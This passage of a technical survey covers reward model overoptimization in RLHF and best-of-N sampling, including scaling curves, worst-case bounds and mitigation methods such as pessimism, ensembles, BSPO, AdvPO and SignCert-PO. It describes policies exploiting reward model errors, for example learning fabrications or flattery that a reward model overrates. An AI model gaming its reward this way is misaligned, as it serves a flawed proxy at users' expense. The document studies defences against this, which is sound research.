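Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% adds 0.39 at N = 16, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds only 0.09. More samples can also make up for lower accuracy. A 70% accurate reward model choosing among about 280 responses does as well as a 90% accurate one choosing among 16.

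The table is optimistic because, in the model behind it, quality never falls as N grows. A developer can check this with Section 2's comparisons between the top-scoring response and a random one. At 80% accuracy, the model predicts that the top response should be better about 74% of the time for N = 4, 87% for N = 16 and 94% for N = 64. Disagreement among labelers will lower all the measured rates somewhat, but if they stop rising or fall as N grows, the table no longer applies.

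### When discounting a score can help

Pessimism has no effect in this model. All scores are equally uncertain, so it lowers them all by the same amount, and the highest-scoring response stays the same. Reinforcement learning doesn't change either, because advantages are measured relative to the average score and the subtraction cancels out. Shrinking all the scores by the same percentage doesn't help much more. It leaves best-of-N unchanged, and in RLHF with a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β.

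Pessimism can help only if some responses to the same prompt have more uncertain scores than others. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar responses and 2 for unfamiliar ones, while true quality has the same distribution for both, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate of a response's quality is then 0.8 times its score if it is familiar and 0.2 times its score if it is unfamiliar. A familiar response that scores 1.5 has an expected quality of 1.2, while an unfamiliar one that scores 2.5 has an expected quality of only 0.5, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice. Subtracting one standard deviation of error from each score gives 1.0 for the familiar response and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one, which leads to the same choice.

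Choosing the response with the highest raw score from eight familiar and eight unfamiliar ones gives an average gain of 0.84, while choosing the one with the highest estimated quality gives 1.31. Both methods use the same reward model, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing which scores to trust.

In practice, a developer has to estimate that uncertainty, for example from disagreement within an ensemble. The calculation also assumes that unfamiliar responses are no better on average than familiar ones, which may be false if training is meant to discover a better way of answering.

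### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Random error cannot explain why true quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues described the fall with two formulas, which later researchers have used as a reference point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, follows

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

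The coefficient a sets how quickly optimization improves quality, and b sets how quickly that improvement diminishes. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between reward models.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
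| d at which all improvement is gone | a / b | e^(a/b) |

Since KL divergence is d², best-of-N loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 7.4 times. In reinforcement learning, small changes in b have a large effect on the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4. Reducing b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of 20.

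Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves, so how well the formulas predict new data matters more than how well they fit the old data. They chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can vary erratically. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one a small reward model scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a response about a tornado, which the reward model scored much higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.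 Most people would presumably prefer the sponge to the potholes, so the gold reward model seems to have made a mistake too.

### How the reward model moves the peak

Larger reward models had higher and later peaks. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for every size, while *b* fell as the reward model grew. They interpret *a* as reflecting the ordinary noise that wastes part of any selection, and *b* as mostly reflecting failures on responses unlike the training data. If so, larger reward models helped reinforcement learning mainly by failing less on unfamiliar responses.

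More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, which would give a loss of 0.693 on test pairs. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

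Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, however they reached that loss, but found only weak evidence for this. In Section 2, reward models with similar accuracy produced very different policies, which is a reason to doubt that the hypothesis holds for reward models with different origins.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both reached their best performance at almost the same KL divergence. The optimization method mattered more than policy size. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for the other.

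The KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several values of β and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A higher β made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much like ending training early. The penalty raised the reward model score at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO itself restrains the policy from moving too far from a recent version, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

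They also used their formula to estimate the value of replacing the reward model during training. If the developer divides the run into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k, assuming the coefficients stay the same. Of the coefficients, only b affects this gain, so new reward models would help with the failures on unfamiliar responses but not with ordinary noise.

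### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement learning curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The same formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one known flaw from the objective is not enough.

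Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer for responses with independent, normally distributed quality. In standard deviations of quality, the gain from any policy is at most

√(2 × min(KL divergence, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part of the limit applies even with perfect knowledge of quality. For N = 16 it is 1.92, not far above the 1.77 that a perfect reward model achieves in the table above. The other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is about √(2 log(2pM)) above average. How the developer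 turns the comparisons into scores makes no difference to this limit.

This means the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by just 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach on 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square-root form specifically.

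Their theory also treats the quality of each response as unrelated to that of any other, whereas a reward model is useful because it can judge responses it has never seen. The close empirical fit on new prompts is therefore encouraging but does not directly confirm the mechanism. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates RLHF, but did not train any policies.

### A floor on the loss

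Measured curves describe particular reward models, whereas *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how much any method could achieve with a reward model of a given quality. The methods it considers can sample responses from the reference policy and see each response's probability and reward model score, but not its true quality.

The answer depends on coverage and on the reward error ε from Section 2, measured here over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. To measure coverage, pick a target policy that one would like to match. The coverage coefficient C is the average, over the target policy's responses, of

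(target policy's probability) / (reference policy's probability)

If the target policy produces only the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, each of them becomes 100 times as likely, so C = 100. A large coefficient means poor coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the target policy by at least

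¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the floor is 0.25, which is a quarter of the range if quality runs from 0 to 1. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the floor to 0.125, but halving ε² lowers it by only 29%.

The product C × ε² appears because the average error can be small even when the error on a small group of responses is large. An average squared error of 0.01 over all responses could come entirely from the best 1% of them. The average squared error within that 1% would then be 1, so the reward model could score a perfect response as worthless. In general, the average error on the target policy's responses is at most √(C × ε²).

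The proof uses a reward model that gives every response the same score. If the method moves far from the reference policy, true quality might be lower on the responses it moved toward, and staying close would have been better. If it stays close, true quality might be higher on the responses it did not move toward. The method cannot distinguish the two cases because the scores are identical in both. Making it more cautious reduces the loss in the first case but increases it in the second.

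### Why best-of-N has a critical N

Best-of-N can do considerably worse than this floor. When quality runs from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues show that its shortfall is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

provided that N is large enough relative to C. The part that falls with N reflects the chance that the sample contains nothing as good as the target policy's responses. The part that grows with N reflects reward model errors. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the average error of the responses it returns can be as large as √(N × ε²). With ε = 0.1, that is 0.4 at N = 16 and 1 at N = 100, where the errors could cover the entire range of quality.

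The two parts balance when N is around

(C × log(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3)

Beyond that critical N, the danger from errors grows faster than the benefit of having more responses to choose from. A more accurate reward model raises the critical N. However, the developer usually doesn't know C or ε for a given prompt, and the right N for one prompt may be wrong for another.

Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N may not reach the floor, which is proportional to ε. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which its shortfall is at least proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the value of N. If the reward error fell to an eighth, the floor would also fall to an eighth, but best-of-N's guarantee would fall only to about a quarter. This is because N controls both how many good responses the method can find and how heavily it relies on the scores, so a developer cannot increase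 one without increasing the other.

Best-of-N does better when the target policy doesn't raise the probability of any single response much more than the rest. Its guarantee then depends on ε in nearly the same way as the floor does. This condition holds for questions with right and wrong answers if the target policy only discards the wrong ones, because the probability of every correct answer then rises by the same factor.

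### Inference-time pessimism

To reach the floor, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 for the policy's own coverage coefficient C. This penalizes the very quantity that allows a small average error to become a large one. The method maximizes

average score − η × χ² divergence

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by (r − t)/η, or by zero if the score r is below a threshold t. The threshold takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

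The algorithm, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, needs no training:

1. Sample N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the multipliers average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through a set of sampled responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier.
4. Return the first response accepted.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and η is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.4 and the multipliers are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method therefore returns the top response about three quarters of the time and the next one about a quarter, whereas Best-of-N would always return the top one.

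The χ² penalty differs most from a KL penalty on rare responses. Suppose a response with a reference probability of 0.1% scores 1 and everything else scores 0.5. With a KL penalty and β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the rare response 96% of the time. With the χ² penalty and η = 0.05, it gives that response 1.1% of the time. Equal coefficients don't make the two penalties equally strong, but the penalties also differ in shape. The probability multiplier grows exponentially with the score under a KL penalty and linearly under a χ² penalty. The χ² penalty therefore keeps the policy from giving a bad response almost every time if the high score is a mistake, but it also prevents nearly all of the improvement if the score is correct.

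The method's shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + η × C + ε²/η

η should be small enough to let the policy move away from the reference policy, but large enough to limit the effect of reward model errors. Setting η to ε/√C makes all three parts equal and gives a guarantee proportional to √(C × ε²), like the floor. For C = 100 and ε = 0.1, η is 0.01. With η fixed, taking more samples never weakens the guarantee, so N can be as large as the computing budget allows.

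The guarantee matches the floor in its dependence on C and ε, though the constants differ. In this example √(C × ε²) is 1, the entire range of quality, so the guarantee is informative only if the reward model is considerably more accurate than this.

### Results with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on questions with checkable answers, using four public reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods selected from 8,192 responses, and inference-time pessimism used the best η for each case. The table gives the results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each figure is pessimism's percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy minus best-of-N's, so a positive figure means pessimism did better.

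| Reward model | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-3B | Phi-3-Mini | Phi-3-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +16.3 | +9.6 | +6.5 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +3.0 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | −10.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

Pessimism helped most when the reward model was poor. With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N made Mistral-7B's accuracy 12.1% lower than it was without selection, and pessimism turned that loss into a 4.2% gain. With ArmoRM, the strongest, best-of-N improved accuracy by 63.7% and pessimism by only 53.2%, about a sixth less.

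Even with OASST, pessimism did little more than reverse the loss caused by best-of-N. Switching to ArmoRM and using ordinary best-of-N gave about 15 times the gain of protecting against OASST's errors.

One of the math problems shows why ArmoRM needed so little protection. Huang and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for thousands of responses from another policy, Gemma-2-2B, and the highest-scoring response was correct. Best-of-N with a large enough N would therefore always answer that problem correctly. They note that pessimism may be too conservative when the reward model already underrates good responses.

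Most of the smaller differences in the table are within the margin of error, and the pattern was less regular on other tasks. On MATH, a harder set of problems, pessimism did better with ArmoRM for both Phi-3 policies but worse for Mistral-7B. The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned its η but left best-of-N at a very large N. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well, as their theory predicts for questions with right and wrong answers.

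### Turning accuracy into an estimate

The floor is a worst case, and it uses squared error rather than pairwise accuracy. A reward model can do well on either measure and poorly on the other, as Section 2 showed, so no general formula converts between them.

The normal-error model does allow a conversion, and comparing its prediction with the floor indicates the possible range. Suppose the target policy produces only the best 1% of responses, which are on average 2.67 standard deviations better than the reference policy's. The next table shows the shortfall from that target when errors are random and the 1% of responses with the highest scores are chosen. It also shows the floor on the shortfall for the same ε, after rescaling the scores to be the best estimates of quality.

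| Pairwise accuracy | ε | Shortfall with random errors | Worst-case floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.81 | 1.10 | 2.02 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

At 80% accuracy, the same average error causes a loss of 0.51 if the errors are random and at least 1.47 if they fall in the worst places. The best way to tell which case is closer to the truth is to compare top-scoring responses with random ones in a pilot run. If the results match the predictions for random errors, a robustness method has little to recover, because the scores already put the responses in the best available order. If stronger selection makes the results worse, some of the loss comes from trusting the wrong scores, and a robustness method may be able to recover that part.

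No robustness method can reduce the loss below the floor. Lowering the floor requires a more accurate reward model or better coverage. If further instruction training made the best responses appear 4% of the time instead of 1%, C would fall from 100 to 25 and the floor would halve, just as it would if ε were halved. The developer would then have to measure ε again, because the new reference policy would produce different responses for the reward model to score.

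## Choosing a robustness method

Robustness methods differ mainly in the warning sign they use, such as distance from the reference policy or disagreement among reward models. A method helps only if its warning sign appears more often on responses the reward model overrates than on good ones.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

In PPO, the KL penalty usually works as a deduction from each response's score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the adjusted score as

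score − β × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

Suppose training has made two responses 100 times as likely as they were at the start. One is an excellent new answer and the other is a fabrication, but the reward model scores both 2.0. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.46 from each score. At β = 0.4, it subtracts 1.84 from each. No value of β can score the excellent answer above the fabrication, because the penalty at any given β depends only on a response's probability before and after training.

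Using a KL penalty therefore means assuming that scores are most reliable near the reference policy. This is reasonable if the reward model was trained on the reference policy's own responses, but doubtful if it was trained on other models' responses, as the UltraFeedback reward model in Section 2 was. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that the responses close to the reference policy only partly overlap with those the reward model can score reliably. A KL limit tight enough to exclude every response it scores unreliably also excludes good responses that it scores reliably.

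Early stopping has the same weakness, because it ends training for all prompts at once, including those where the scores are still reliable. Choosing when to stop also requires an outside measure of quality, such as fresh human labels at each checkpoint. Capping the reward model's score requires fewer labels but is less dependable. Dai and colleagues tested constrained PPO, an earlier method that holds the score below a threshold found in previous runs. The reward model's score stayed near the threshold while the gold score kept changing, presumably because many responses can earn the same reward model score.

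### Staying within the reward model's data

Dai and colleagues propose behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which restrains the policy based on the reward model's training data instead of how far the policy has moved. BSPO treats a token (a word or part of a word) as supported if it could have come next in the reward model's training responses. To estimate this, Dai and colleagues train the reward model to predict the next token as well as output a score. In theory, an unsupported token has probability zero, but neural networks almost never output exactly zero, so in practice BSPO needs a small cutoff instead.

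PPO also trains a value function, which estimates the final score that a partly written response will lead to. BSPO gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and doesn't change the values of the others. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose any of three next tokens, with estimated values of 0.9, 0.7 and 1.4. The average is 1.0, so ordinary PPO makes only the third token more likely. If that token is unsupported and the lowest possible value is −2, the average falls to −0.13 and training makes the other two more likely. Once the policy no longer chooses the third token, the average is 0.8 and training favors the first token, as it would have if the third had never been an option.

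Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, BSPO converges to the policy that the reward model rates highest among those that use only supported tokens. If the training data contains plenty of flattery and the reward model overrates it, BSPO does not correct the error, because the flattery is fully supported.

Lack of support is still a useful sign that the reward model may be wrong about a response. Dai and colleagues collected responses from training runs and paired them with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold reward model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. But 58.1% is better than chance, so some of the responses that BSPO suppresses deserved their high scores. A single unsupported token counts against a response, however good the rest is. Dai and colleagues also warn that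 an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

BSPO needs the reward model's training data and a reward model trained with the extra output. The KL penalty needs only a copy of the reference policy to calculate probabilities.

### Combining the scores of several reward models

An ensemble provides information about individual scores. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, starting each with a different random score layer and showing it the data in a different order. They didn't split the data among the members, because reward models trained on less data performed worse. They then compared three ways of combining the scores:

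- The mean averages the members' scores. It reduces random noise but doesn't penalize disagreement, so one member that badly overrates a response can still pull its score up.
- The minimum, which they call worst-case optimization, uses the lowest score. It protects against an overrated response as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean.

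Suppose five reward models score a response 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and −1.2. A second response is bland but acceptable, and all five score it 1.0. The table also includes the entropic score, which is derived below.

| Rule | Disputed response | Bland response | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.00 | Disputed |
| Minimum | −1.20 | 1.00 | Bland |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.34 | 1.00 | Bland |
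| Entropic score with β = 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 | Bland |

The variance here is 2.125, the sum of squared deviations divided by four. Coste and colleagues divide by five, which gives a variance of 1.7 and a penalized score of 0.55. The bland response scores higher either way, but a value of λ tuned with one formula will make the penalty slightly too strong or too weak with the other.

Choosing the bland response is right if the dissenting member's low score reflects a real flaw, such as a fabricated source. If that score is wrong, pessimism selects a response worth 1 over one worth about 2.

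Suppose the disputed response is worth −1.2 if the dissenter is right and 2.05, the average of the other four scores, if the dissenter is wrong. The bland response is then the better choice if the dissenter is right more than 32% of the time. The mean gives the disputed response the score it would deserve if the dissenter were right 20% of the time. The equivalent figure is 53% for the variance penalty, 55% for the entropic score and 100% for the minimum. A developer can check which figure is closest to the truth by collecting responses that only one member scores badly and having people judge them.

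### The entropic score

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the three rules. Imagine an adversary who can give some ensemble members more weight than others in order to make the average score as low as possible. The adversary starts from equal weights p and pays a cost for changing them to q. The resulting score is the smallest possible value of

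average of r under q + β × KL(q ‖ p)

To find it, let C be the ordinary average of exp(−r/β) over the members, and define a set of weights q* by

q* = p × exp(−r/β) / C

Taking logarithms and substituting turns the adversary's total into

−β log C + β × KL(q ‖ q*)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q*. The adversary therefore chooses q*, and the score is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

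where E is the average over the members.

With β = 1, the adversary puts 87% of the weight on the dissenting score in the five-score example. This lowers the weighted average to −0.76, but the penalty for changing the weights adds 1.03, so the total is 0.26.

When β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. Between these extremes, expanding the logarithm gives

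mean − variance / (2β) + further terms

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the further terms are all zero. The variance penalty is then exactly right, with λ = 1/(2β).

| β | Weight on the dissenter | Entropic score | Mean − variance / (2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 87% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | −1.04 | −9.2 |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | −1.18 | −105 |

At low β, the variance formula produces scores far below every member's score. It also wrongly penalizes a response for one unusually high score. If four members score a response 1 and the fifth scores it 6, the mean is 2 and the variance is 5, so with λ = 0.5 the penalized score is −0.5, which is lower than all five scores. The entropic score at β = 1 is 1.22, slightly above the minimum, because the adversary puts little weight on the unusually high score.

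Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula for small ensembles because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. This advice is hard to follow if β is also the KL coefficient. One of the coefficients that Coste and colleagues used in training was 0.01, which would make λ equal to 50. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for both only for simplicity, and they allow the adversary's coefficient to be a multiple of the KL coefficient. In practice, the developer has to choose that multiple, much like λ.

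The mathematics also doesn't require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues treat the policy as a probability estimate and average over the uncertainty about the reward, which yields the mirror image of the pessimistic formula, β log E[exp(r/β)]. This version scores the disputed response at 1.84, well above its mean reward, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. A developer who prefers the pessimistic version is assuming that optimization will favor overrated responses.

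### Calibration and the cost of an ensemble

The entropic score depends on the ensemble being calibrated, meaning that the spread of its scores matches the size of its actual errors. The penalty is proportional to the variance, so an ensemble with half the correct spread applies only a quarter of the correct penalty. Tuning λ, instead of calculating it from β, can correct for this.

Ordinary reward model training makes calibration harder because it gives the same label to a response that 51% of people prefer and one that 99% prefer. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the degree of confidence in the label and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

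Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the variance is about 71% of its value. In the five-score example, nearly all of the variance comes from one member. If the developer had trained only the other four, the variance would have been 0.017 and the penalty would have been close to zero.

The minimum also depends on the number of members. If their errors are independent and normal, the expected minimum is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean for five scores and 1.54 below for ten. Adding members makes the rule more pessimistic even if the reward models are just as accurate.

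An ensemble of five full-sized reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one model. The models can share most of their layers to save memory, but then they also share any errors from those layers. Hahami and colleagues mention another option, a Bayesian last layer, which estimates the mean and variance of the reward for each response in a single pass through one reward model.

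Pessimism over an ensemble can work without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference comparisons, and the implied score of a response is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and takes the lowest implied score for each response. The reference probabilities cancel, so apart from a correction for each prompt, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it.

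Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The lowest values for each response are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which become 20%, 40% and 40% when rescaled to add up to 1. The response that the first member gives the highest probability is now the least likely. Barla and colleagues sample a response from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by that member's probability. The lowest values add up to 0.5, so the method needs two attempts on average here, and it needs more when the members disagree more.

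### Mixing the ordinary score with the worst case

Taking the minimum every time may be too cautious when most scores are right. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, therefore train the policy to maximize

w × nominal return + (1 − w) × worst-case return

The nominal return is the policy's average score from the reward function that seems most trustworthy, minus the KL penalty. The worst-case return instead uses whichever reward function in a set gives the policy the lowest average score. The weight w sets how much the nominal return counts relative to the worst-case return. The objective is ordinary RLHF when w = 1 and counts only the worst case when w = 0.

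Yan and colleagues get all of these scores from one reward model with five output heads. They first train an ordinary reward model with a single head. They then attach five heads to its shared layers and train them with a squared-error loss, assigning each example to a head at random. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. For each response, the nominal score comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation.

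If the most certain head in the five-score example is the one that scored 2.0, and the worst case is the minimum score, the mixed score at w = 0.6 is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × (−1.2) = 0.72. The bland response still wins, though it would lose if w were above 0.69. If the most certain head is the one that scored −1.2, the mixed score is −1.2 for any w. The method therefore assumes that a head with a small standard deviation is right, and it fails when that head is wrong.

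The objective averages each head's rewards over all responses and then takes the lowest average, which is less pessimistic than taking the lowest reward for each response separately. Suppose one head scores two responses 1 and 0, another scores them 0 and 1, and the policy gives each response half the time. Both heads give the policy an average of 0.5, so its worst-case return is 0.5. Taking the lowest reward for each response first would give 0 for both, and therefore an average of 0. When Yan and colleagues explain why their method works, they describe it as selecting the minimum reward, which is the more pessimistic version.

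They also argue that underrating responses does less harm than overrating them. Most prompts have several good answers, so a policy that misses one can still find another, whereas a high score for a bad answer teaches the policy to give it. This argument is persuasive for open-ended requests but weaker for hard problems with a single correct approach, where a low score may keep the policy from learning the only response worth learning.

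Yan and colleagues add that taking the minimum is safer if the reward model's scores are random, because it makes the scores more similar, and identical scores would leave the policy unchanged. By this argument, the mean would be safer still. With five independent heads whose random scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation is about 0.67 for the minimum and 0.45 for the mean. GRPO's usual rescaling of advantages would cancel this reduction in spread in both cases.

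### AdvPO and uncertainty in the last layer

A developer with only one reward model can estimate uncertainty from the model's internals. The reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these features. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the features are good and that most of the error comes from the weights. This is plausible because the features come largely from pretraining on huge amounts of text, while the weights come only from the preference data.

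Their estimate of a score's uncertainty is

b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where e is the response's features, M summarizes the features of all the responses in the reward model's training data, and b sets the overall scale. If many training responses had a certain feature, M is large in that direction and the uncertainty is small. Suppose a reward model has two features, M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is 1. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.5. The theorem behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, so for a real reward model it is an approximation.

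Subtracting this uncertainty from each score would already be a form of pessimism. Zhang and colleagues instead propose AdvPO, short for adversarial policy optimization. It imagines an adversary who chooses one set of plausible weights for all responses at once, to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with a set of reference responses. If g is the policy's average features minus the average features of the reference responses, the adversary lowers the policy's advantage over them by

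b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

A shared adversary is less pessimistic because it can't lower every score. Suppose response X has features (0, 1), response Y has features (0, −1), and the reference responses' features average zero. X and Y each have an uncertainty of 0.5, so a separate penalty would deduct 0.5 from both scores. Reducing the weight on the second feature would lower X's score but raise Y's. If the policy produces X and Y equally often, g is zero and AdvPO applies no penalty.

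If the policy drifts towards X and produces it 60% of the time, AdvPO deducts 0.5 for X and adds 0.5 for Y, for an overall penalty of 0.1. If the policy had drifted towards Y, X would get the bonus, although X's uncertainty would be the same. AdvPO is thus better at restraining the policy as a whole from moving in an uncertain direction than at identifying individual scores that are wrong.

The reference responses, which can come from users or from the initial policy, keep the method from becoming too cautious if they are reasonably good. Zhang and colleagues calculate M⁻¹ once, before training the policy. Calculating the uncertainty of each response then takes about d² operations for d features. Calculating M requires the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they download a reward model.

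### Caution about unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* presents a best-of-N method that doesn't need this data. Some reinforcement learning systems encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations where a small predictor network makes large errors. The method instead treats large prediction errors as a reason to distrust a score.

The method works in four steps:

1. Collect prompts similar to those the system will face, and sample responses from the reference policy.
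2. Train a small predictor to reproduce the features that one of the reward model's internal layers computes for these responses.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predicted features and the actual ones.
4. Subtract λ times this error from the reward model's score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

Rescaling gives the scores and the errors each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on typical responses, which puts them in the same units. A familiar candidate can then beat an unusual one with a higher raw score, as in Section 3's example.

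Training the predictor requires no labels. Each candidate then needs one pass through the predictor and one through the first layers of the reward model, and both can run in parallel with the scoring. The χ² penalty from Section 3 restrains the whole distribution of returned responses. The paper criticizes it for treating all atypical responses alike, whereas Caution can penalize responses more heavily the more unusual they are.

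The prediction error still measures how unusual a response is rather than how wrong its score is, so caution can also penalize excellent new answers. Because the predictor learns from the reference policy's responses, any mistake the policy makes regularly will have a low prediction error. The paper proves that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, but the proof assumes conditions under which unfamiliarity is a good sign of error.

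### SignCert-PO and fragile advantages

A wrong score does the most damage in reinforcement learning when it gives the advantage the wrong sign, because training then encourages a response it should discourage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), which gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage.

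Let v be the weights of the reward model's last layer, h the features of one response, and h̄ the average features of all the responses sampled for the same prompt. The advantage is

A = v · (h − h̄)

If the weights change by u, the advantage changes by u · (h − h̄). For a change of a given length, this is largest when u points in the same direction as h − h̄, or in the opposite one, and it then equals the length of u times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

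Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Now suppose the weights could be wrong by any amount up to δ. The worst such error reduces the size of the advantage from |A| to |A| − δ‖h − h̄‖. Dividing by |A| gives the weight by which SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage:

1 − δ/Δ

The next table applies this to four responses to one prompt, with v = (1, 0) and δ = 0.2. Their features differ from the average by (0.5, 0) for A, (0.3, 2) for B, and (−0.4, −1) for each of C and D.

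| Response | Advantage | ‖h − h̄‖ | Δ | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.02 | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| C and D | −0.40 | 1.08 | 0.37 | 0.46 | −0.18 |

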